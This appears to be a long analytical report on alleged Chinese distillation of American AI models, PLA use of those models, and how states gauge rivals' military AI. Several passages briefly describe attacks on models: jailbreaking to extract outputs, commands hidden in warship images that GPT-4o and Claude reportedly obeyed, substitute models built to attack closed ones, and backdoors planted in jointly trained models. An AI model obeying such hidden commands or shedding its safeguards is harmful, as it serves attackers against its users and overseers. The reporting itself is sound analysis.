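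Distillation does not give a copier white-box access, because the copier never sees the teacher model's weights. The copier also still needs its own base model and the chips to train it. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that a model's architecture and its efficiency in use do not carry over either, and that Chinese laboratories worked these out themselves. The paper has a point, since neither is visible in a model's answers. The student model also learns only what the copier asks about and the teacher knows. Questioning a commercial model cannot, for example, produce secret sonar recordings that were never in its training data.

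Anthropic has warned that distilled models may lack the original model's safeguards. Someone who collects a model's answers about software to train a copy has no reason to collect its refusals to help with weapons. The missing safeguards are a bigger worry in a model that ends up in military hands than in a customer-service chatbot.

### What American agencies allege

American companies made the first detailed accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic has also attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for the other three companies.

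The White House repeated the charge on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of an "industrial-scale" effort to copy American AI models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes its passage on method, which mentions tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, or wording requests to get past a model's restrictions. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) goes further and describes foreigners breaking into American networks, but the passage on method describes people misusing accounts. Kratsios also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses and that the copies do not match all of the originals' abilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns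 to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the memorandum came out a month before Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, so Washington had a diplomatic reason to raise the subject then.

The fullest official account is advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, the FBI and America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 8 September. The agencies name six companies and accuse them of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

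| Company | When | Models it allegedly copied from | Skills it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, images |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
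| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding, agents |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Reasoning |

None of these skills is specifically military. Coding comes closest, because a model that writes good software can also help attack software. The agencies warn that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. Their warning is not evidence that this has happened.

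The companies allegedly reached the American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. They also shared pools of premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs of such customers, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. An AI company can see these patterns in its own records, which makes the claim of mass collection fairly credible.

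It is much harder to tell from outside how much the collected answers contributed to the finished models. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy, but usage records alone cannot show that. They also write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, GPT-5 that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but those two American models came out too late to help train the original R1.

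Tests on the models give some support to the accusation. Cheung describes a study, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that used jailbreaks to check whether Chinese models would reveal a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as OpenAI's creation. But the web is full of text generated with ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could pick up the same habit. DeepSeek has said that V3's training data came from web pages and that the company did not intentionally use OpenAI's outputs, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

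A watermark would be better evidence. This is a faint statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, and it can survive in another model trained on that model's text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. If the government published the tests, outside researchers could check them.

### Is distillation espionage?

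The Chinese government rejects the accusations. It calls American policy AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things. In July, Moonshot denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation and credited its own innovations.

The Fudan scholars make the fullest case that distillation is ordinary practice. They note that American universities trained two well-known early models, Alpaca and Vicuna, on material from OpenAI's GPT models, and that Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate. They also see a double standard. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and Elon Musk mocked it for complaining about the theft of material it had itself stolen. The scholars think the American laboratories, which spend billions of dollars on a training run, want their government to protect that investment from cheaper competitors.

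The scholars' other main example, which they present as an American firm distilling a Chinese model, is weaker. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not mention it, which was embarrassing. But the company did not need thousands of false accounts to use Kimi, because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on, while the American companies forbid the use of their outputs to train competing models.

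Whether distillation breaks any law is unsettled. A legal scholar at Xiangtan University, whose work Cheung summarises, argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does, so a student model that learns only a skill does not infringe it. He considers the American companies' contract terms practically unenforceable. He also proposes that Beijing let Chinese companies distil foreign models for a set fee, even without the foreign companies' consent.

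On the public evidence, the alleged campaigns do not amount to espionage, because nobody has shown that the companies collected for a state. The agencies write only that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed. False identities and evasion on this scale still go well beyond a normal dispute over terms of use, and an intelligence service could collect the same material in the same way.

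### Military researchers as users

Some Chinese military researchers write openly about using American models. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) carries a July Reuters investigation based on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases in the literature.

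The clearest case comes from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its researchers wanted a tool to summarise software code, but could not send classified material to an outside company. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries, then used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or brevity. Reuters describes the unit as working on military intelligence and cyber warfare. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because its number begins with 96.

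Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a program that sorts social media posts. They suggested using the program for monitoring and content moderation. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China or to companies under Beijing's control.

Two other projects are closer to combat. A 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology describes shrinking an image-processing model to fit on drones, so that they can navigate and help choose targets after losing their radio link. In simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences used distillation to run target recognition on battlefield hardware. But Military Times does not name an American teacher model in either case, and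 an army can shrink its own model without using an American one. The named American models were used for more routine work, such as summarising code, and were not the best of their time. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in the Claude 3 family.

Cheung warns against taking comfort from this. Chinese journals often publish one to two years after the work is done, so the papers mostly show what researchers did with the models of 2023 and 2024. Researchers also have good reason not to publish their most useful results. Both points are sound, but they only show that there could be more than the papers report. A published experiment also does not mean that a military unit uses the result.

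Some of Cheung's evidence should be treated with caution. The footnotes for three of the studies appear to be swapped, so the footnote for the study on Claude and social media leads to an article about attacks on military command systems. Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide a model's origins. Judging by its title and Cheung's note, that paper is about planting a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together, which is a different problem from copying Claude or GPT.

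Several of the other papers are about defeating models. A group from Air Force Engineering University and other military bodies distilled several models into a substitute they could examine freely, then used it to develop attacks on models they could not see inside. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. That result matters to any army that uses such a model to sort reconnaissance photographs. The PLA also worries about its own models, and in January 2026 researchers at its Army Engineering University published a way to protect a model from rivals who try to copy it using its outputs.

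Before this, Chinese military researchers had an easier source in models that anyone could download. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that six researchers, from institutions including two under the Academy of Military Sciences, had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama 13B, an early language model from Meta. They trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogue records to answer questions for intelligence work, and hoped to use it later for planning and command decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service.

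Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could do little to enforce them once the weights were public. Meta said the role of one outdated model was irrelevant compared with China's own investment in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but such a small data set could at most have taught the model some military vocabulary and the form its answers should take.

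### From Chinese companies to the armed forces

The PLA does not need to distil models itself if it can use models from Chinese companies that have done so. There is good evidence that it wants these models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examines requests in which the PLA invited suppliers to install models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. An earlier Reuters analysis, summarised by The Decoder, found several procurement documents that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It also covered a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a planning team. That figure measures speed and is little evidence of the quality of the assessments.

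An army's request to suppliers is strong evidence that it wants a system, but weaker evidence that it uses one, since the contract may fail or the system may disappoint. The request also doesn't show that DeepSeek itself helped, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and any contractor can install them, as the ChatBIT team did with Llama. Even if DeepSeek learned a good deal from Claude or GPT, the public record doesn't show how much of its value to an army comes from that part of its training.

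The most direct allegation of a tie between one of the six companies and the PLA concerns Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI. It appears in a November 2026 report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations, and a separate classified annex. Zhipu is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts US exports to listed companies.

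The committees are not neutral. Their chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove, and the report recommends building an American alternative. Its finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on American models is also not fully independent, because the committees drew on the September advisory. They also received classified briefings and obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind Cursor, but these three companies use Chinese models and would know little about how Zhipu trained its models or what it does for the PLA.

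The technical part of the case against Zhipu is stronger. The committees cite an American developer that tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September and found it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. NIST, America's standards institute, called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Any army can download the model, so the Cyberspace Force doesn't need an arrangement with Zhipu to get it. Proof of a tie would matter more for deciding whether to punish the company than for estimating what the PLA can do.

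## How well do states know how good their rivals' military AI is?

States can see what their rivals buy, build and publish far more easily than they can judge how well those rivals' military AI would perform in a war. A large data centre shows up on satellite images, and armies announce many of their contracts. But even the owner of a target-recognition model may not know whether it will still work in fog, under jamming or when tired soldiers use it. Intelligence agencies have to infer quality from indirect signs, and this method has failed badly before. In the late 1950s, Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to be ahead.

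### The visible signs

| Sign | What it reveals | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much AI a state can train and run | The chips may be for civilian use, and middlemen can hide the real buyer |
| Data centres and power use | The size of a computing site and when it starts work | The same building can serve an army or an online shop |
| Procurement notices | What an army wants, who supplies it and sometimes the price | They leave out secret purchases, and a contract is not a working system |
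| Research papers | Which problems researchers work on and what worries them | They appear late, and authors may hold back their best results |
| Exercises | How commanders plan to use AI | Organisers script them, sometimes with foreign observers in mind |
| Battlefield use | How a system performs against a real enemy | The results apply to one war and one version, and both sides exaggerate |
| Tests of released models | What a model can do, by direct measurement | They leave out secret models and military versions |

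Computing is the easiest part of AI to see because frontier models need so much of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. An analyst can use a site's power supply to estimate roughly how many chips it can run. If a site can draw 150 megawatts, and each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and networking, the site can run at most about 100,000 chips. The estimate will be wrong if the analyst has guessed the wrong type of chip, and it doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

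Purchase records can show whether an army is getting chips at all. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, examined Chinese military purchases since 2020. It found no significant fall in the number of AI chips acquired by bodies tied to the PLA after Washington tightened its export controls in 2022. This is evidence that the controls did not cut the PLA off from AI chips, but the number of chips is a poor guide to their quality. Some purchase notices mention neural processing units, a label that covers anything from a small part in a camera to a powerful server chip.

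Military researchers can be surprisingly frank in their papers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report by the research centre CSET at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was still behind the American military in developing and fielding AI. They know the PLA better than foreigners do, but anyone who wants a bigger budget has reason to stress how far behind the PLA is. The articles date from 2020 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to the PLA today.

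War gives the best evidence of how well a rival's military AI works. Russia and Ukraine can watch each other's drones succeed and fail every day, and study the ones they capture. The United States and China can't observe each other this way. American analysts can't study the PLA's AI in combat because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese analysts could learn something from the American use of Maven against Iran, but Iran's defences differ from China's.

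Tests of released models come closest to a direct measurement, and they produce the most quoted figures. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites assessments that put Chinese open models three to six months behind the best American ones, and broader estimates from the research group Epoch AI of closer to seven months. These figures are less exact than they look. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that it is harder to know what a model is capable of now that many models can reason at length before they answer. A model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has much more computing power. A tester who spends $10 on a problem could therefore underestimate a model that an army would run for $10,000.

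Distillation, a way of copying another model's abilities, also makes the comparison harder. American agencies believe it has helped Chinese companies narrow the gap, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. If so, a Chinese model's score may overstate what its makers could achieve on their own. This makes no difference to a soldier facing the model today, but it matters a great deal for predicting how good the next one will be. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are also competing in areas other than the most advanced models. A drone maker, for example, cares more about a small model that runs on a cheap chip than about the top-ranked model.

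### What stays hidden

A rival usually learns about a new training method only when a model built with it appears, and sometimes not even then. Models that a state or company keeps private are even harder to judge. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the Cipher Brief that China operates non-public models, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. China has the same problem judging the United States, since outsiders know little about how the NSA has adapted Mythos.

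Even a state with a copy of a rival's model would struggle to judge how reliable it is in combat, because test results depend on whether the test images resemble the next battlefield. Results from the Ukrainian data team's images of disguised Russian tanks, for instance, would be a poor guide to the model's performance over the sea.

The skill of the units that use the system may matter most. According to the Cipher Brief, armies need years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle, so a lead of a few months in models means little by itself. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well an army assimilates it. He compared an army that fails to do so to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. This kind of failure is hard to see from outside. A foreign analyst might know how many Americans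 use Maven without knowing how many trust its suggestions too much or ignore them.

### A worked estimate from Chinese contracts

One of the most detailed public estimates shows how much analysts can learn about a rival's military AI without secret information. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and used language models to sort them. They then used language models to extract the price, the winner and the other bidders from each notice, and checked a sample by hand. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company if the subsidiary's website named one.

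The notices give a good picture of who supplies the PLA. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Eleven of the 15 biggest winners still came from the old defence establishment, either state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. But nearly three quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and together the group won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

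The prices are much less informative. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. If the other contracts cost the same on average, the total would be around $730 million over two years. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, so these contracts would make up roughly a tenth of one percent of it. The PLA has made AI central to its plans and almost certainly spends far more on it than that. Most of the money is probably in classified contracts, or inside the budgets of larger weapons programmes that no keyword search would find.

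The trend is uncertain too. The PLA published 1,039 of the notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as a 16 percent rise, but its own counts give 20 percent. The total value rose by 12.5 percent. The researchers lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023 and say they cannot draw definitive conclusions from the figures, yet they conclude that the PLA "significantly expanded" its purchases of AI. Their caution is safer than that conclusion, since the number of notices could also have risen because the PLA became more open about what it bought.

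The study defines AI broadly to include virtual reality, logistics systems and factory robots. South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* describes some of the contracts. A drone maker in Chengdu sold the PLA a full combat system, and a Beijing university was to improve how groups of drones coordinate and find targets. Another company won work on virtual drone training and displaying marine data. Counting contracts gives them all equal weight, although a commander facing the PLA would care far more about the first two.

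An earlier study from CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020. The later study's count is about four times as high, but the two studies drew on different collections of records, so the difference partly reflects the change in method rather than growth in the PLA's purchases.

Requests for bids describe the product in more detail than award notices do. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) reviewed thousands of PLA requests from the same two years, covering AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance, targeting and other uses. A request may be a sign of weakness, since an army seldom advertises for something it already does well. None of these studies can show whether the finished product worked.

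### What governments have ordered

American orders on AI intelligence have shifted from catching foreign spies towards measuring foreign AI. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave officials 90 days to recommend how the intelligence agencies could better identify foreign spying threats to American AI, and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain that foreigners might disrupt. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the White House called collecting intelligence on rivals' operations against the American AI industry a "top-tier intelligence priority". The memorandum's public part did not order an estimate of how good rivals' military AI was. Its classified annex dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI and may have gone further.

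CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at a Washington think tank, reproduces two relevant recommendations from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The first was to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. The second was for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile security services had adopted AI. Judging who is ahead requires information about both American and foreign forces. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought such comparisons were badly needed. He wrote that the intelligence agencies usually study other countries while the Commerce Department studies the United States, and that the government rarely combines the two.

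The plan made recommendations, but a binding order followed on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cancelled Biden's memorandum and is now in force. In it, Trump orders the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, including chips, data, models, uses and government policy. The State Department is to work out how to share the findings with allies. Many of the memorandum's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but this one has none. Officials had 90 days to write a classified annex, so any detailed list of targets is probably secret.

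In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that tracking emerging technologies had been his highest priority, "right up there with China", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March called China "the most capable competitor in this field", but that ranking does not show how large the gap is.

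The government's tests of Chinese models are more precise. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. The cyber results, like NIST's later finding on Zhipu's model, bear directly on military AI because a model that can break into computers can do so for an army. The Action Plan had also asked CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which have little bearing on military ability.

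China and Russia do not publish orders of this kind, so outsiders see only fragments of their efforts. The hackers who went after the passwords of American AI policy specialists may have wanted to know how Washington rates Chinese AI, and those who breached an American intelligence analysis system could have learned the same thing. Nobody has shown that either group was looking for this. China also has less need to spy because American officials talk openly about systems such as Maven.

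### How China guards its own AI

Beijing tries to limit what foreigners learn about Chinese AI. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, has publicly warned about foreign theft of the country's AI secrets. Such warnings encourage citizens to report suspicious foreigners, and outsiders cannot easily check the claims in them.

China has reportedly limited travel by its AI experts as well. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, or that Washington might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff had been made to hand in their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the limits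 also mean that Chinese researchers who stay at home hear less about what their American rivals are doing.

### Is AI progress too hard to observe?

Poor estimates are more dangerous if states intend to use force based on them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage a state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They think the prospect of sabotage could deter the attempt, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. MAIM can work only if each state knows roughly how far its rivals' AI has progressed.

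The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states are likely both to overestimate and to underestimate their rivals' AI progress. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. American spies might also miss a new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

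Much of Arnold's argument is that observers can easily count chips, computing power and data centres, but can miss progress that comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn more from the same data. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which needed far less money and equipment than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 supports his point about counting chips, but it is weaker evidence that progress is hidden. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model two months earlier, and in December 2024 it published a detailed technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. Anyone could have read the report, so officials were surprised at least partly because they hadn't paid attention.

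Spies would also have no time to confirm what they had seen if a laboratory could go from a breakthrough to superintelligence in days. Arnold thinks this would tempt each side to strike early, because each would know that the other was making the same calculation. There are many laboratories to watch, often with several sites each, and the AI tools that are supposed to help inspectors did not yet exist when he wrote. He expects China to have the easier task, because American laboratories are poorly protected, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps the Americans.

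Arnold thinks espionage can also make matters worse. A spy with enough access to measure a rival's progress could also steal the work, and the rival can't tell which the spy came to do. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look worse than it is.

Other writers share his doubts. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, questions whether great powers would see a rival approaching the critical threshold. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of disaster from advanced AI, argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that states could not monitor them.

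Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold a month later. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also think there would be more time than the critics fear, because in most projections AI systems that do their own research take months or years to reach superintelligence. In the meantime, rivals could discuss their red lines and agree on inspections of data centres.

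This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it includes the admission that states see each other's progress poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja do argue that security at most laboratories is lax enough for well-resourced states to get their information. But if Arnold is right about how closely China guards its companies, this helps China much more than the United States.

Arnold was writing about superintelligence. The military AI in use today is easier to assess in some ways and harder in others. Armies capture drones and take them apart, which nobody can do with a data centre in another country. But a drone's vision model is small enough to train without a giant computing site, so the signs that reveal a frontier project would be missing. A software update can also change how a whole fleet of drones behaves overnight, and an enemy who has studied last month's version may learn of the change only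 when the drones next attack.

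## Why do states fear having second-rate military AI?

A state has second-rate military AI when its systems are good enough to use but clearly worse than a likely opponent's. Governments fear this because it could lose them a war. They also know too little about each other's progress to be sure they aren't already in that position.

The argument that states have no choice but to compete is older than today's models. In 2016, campaigners hoped that a ban on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a human decision, would keep AI from becoming a new field of military competition. Geist (2016) replied in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that the competition was well under way, because AI research had long been closely linked to defence. He also pointed out that a ban would not cover some of the riskiest military uses of AI, which don't involve a weapon choosing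 its own target. He thought states should manage the race, and that AI researchers could help by watching for dangerous developments and starting informal talks that might lead to treaties.

Geist's history shows that armies wanted AI, but armies fund plenty of research without racing anyone. The claim that no major state will accept weaker military AI than its rivals is stronger, and it depends on four premises: AI can decide battles, states that start late struggle to catch up, rivals will not hold back, and falling behind is worse than building military AI.

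### Can AI decide battles?

In the opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues forcefully, mainly from the war in Ukraine, that weaker military AI can put a state at a disadvantage in war. He writes that drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, and that Ukraine hit about 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026. He puts Russia's losses at 35,000 soldiers a month, against about 29,000 recruits. Some of these figures come from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who has reason to choose encouraging ones. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of casualties.

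These figures measure what drones do, and many drones use little AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that people still steered most drones at the front by remote control and that the drones did not really work together. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers say autonomous navigation has raised the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which is a better measure of what AI adds. Even if the true gain were half as large, an army without autonomous navigation would need about three times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

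The war against Iran fits the premise less well. The United States had the best AI in the world, and Maven reportedly helped it strike thousands of targets. Ferguson nevertheless thinks it lost the war, because it had too few cheap drones and too little protection against Iran's. That the United States lost is his judgement, but his explanation is sensible, and it makes AI only one part of military power. The other parts are drone factories, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use all of these, which he thinks may be the most important.

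AI could become more decisive as drones learn to cooperate. Scharre contrasts 10,000 drones looking for targets separately with 10,000 that coordinate. A coordinated swarm could attack from several directions at once and reroute its communications when the enemy destroys part of the network. No human commander could direct that many drones individually, and armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies for the same reason. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s because people may react too slowly. If swarms work as Scharre imagines, an army that relied on human reactions could lose to one that didn't, but he expects the change to take decades.

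### Is a late start hard to make up?

Good military AI depends partly on things that take years to build. Ukrainian companies now change their drones every few weeks in response to reports from the front, but a country at peace has no such reports to learn from. For that reason, Ferguson considers China severely short of military training data. Factories are also slow to build. Ukraine expects to make about ten million drones in 2026, while an American plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027.

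Catching up on models is easier. Chinese companies trail the best American ones by months, and free software gives any drone maker a reasonable start. Early buyers also risk filling warehouses with equipment that soon goes out of date, while a latecomer can skip that generation. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying in September 2026 that better technology sometimes appears before an army has finished buying the previous generation.

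Scharre thinks having a technology first, or having the best version of it, matters less than working out how to use it. The history of the tank supports him. In 1940 France had roughly as many tanks as Germany, many with thicker armour, but the Germans had worked out how to use theirs together. This should reassure a state whose models are slightly behind, but worry one whose officers distrust the software or have never trained with it, because buying a better model won't solve that problem.

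### Will rivals hold back?

There is little sign that states will accept falling behind in AI. Russian President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the country that leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and that same year China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Even a state that believes it is ahead in military AI can fear falling behind. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting AI, but he ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins". The strategy calls for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A board meets monthly to remove obstacles and can waive any requirement that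 isn't in law. One of seven leading projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027. Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped defeat a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France eventually won the war.

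For now the command is only a plan. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Ukraine and Russia already have separate drone forces, so the United States is following them in this respect.

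Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized". They describe a progression from mechanised forces, to forces that depend on networks and precise information, to forces in which AI does much of the sensing, planning and fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in technology, and admitted that the PLA was far behind the world's leading armed forces. PLA officers made similar complaints about AI in the articles from 2020 to 2022 that CSET studied. Some Americans worry instead that the United States will fall behind. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, the guest feared that bureaucracy was slowing the Pentagon's use of AI and that the PLA might be better placed to adopt it.

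An army can field competitive drones without strong national AI, as Russia has done. Ferguson thinks Russia lags badly in everything from chips to advanced models, partly because about a million people, many of them highly educated, left the country after the invasion of 2022. Yet it has fielded the V2U, an unusually autonomous drone, because building a drone's small vision model doesn't require a frontier laboratory.

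A middle power such as Britain can't outspend the United States or China. In 2025 its government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. That is about 3 percent of what the Pentagon has requested for AI computing alone. Analysts disagree about whether AI will help such countries. Scharre thinks cheap drones favour smaller forces, and points out that Ukraine sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. Ferguson calls the idea that drone warfare favours small states a "dangerous illusion", because he expects large drone forces to depend on huge data centres. Ukraine's success at sea is solid evidence for Scharre's view, while Ferguson is predicting the effects of weapons that are only beginning to appear.

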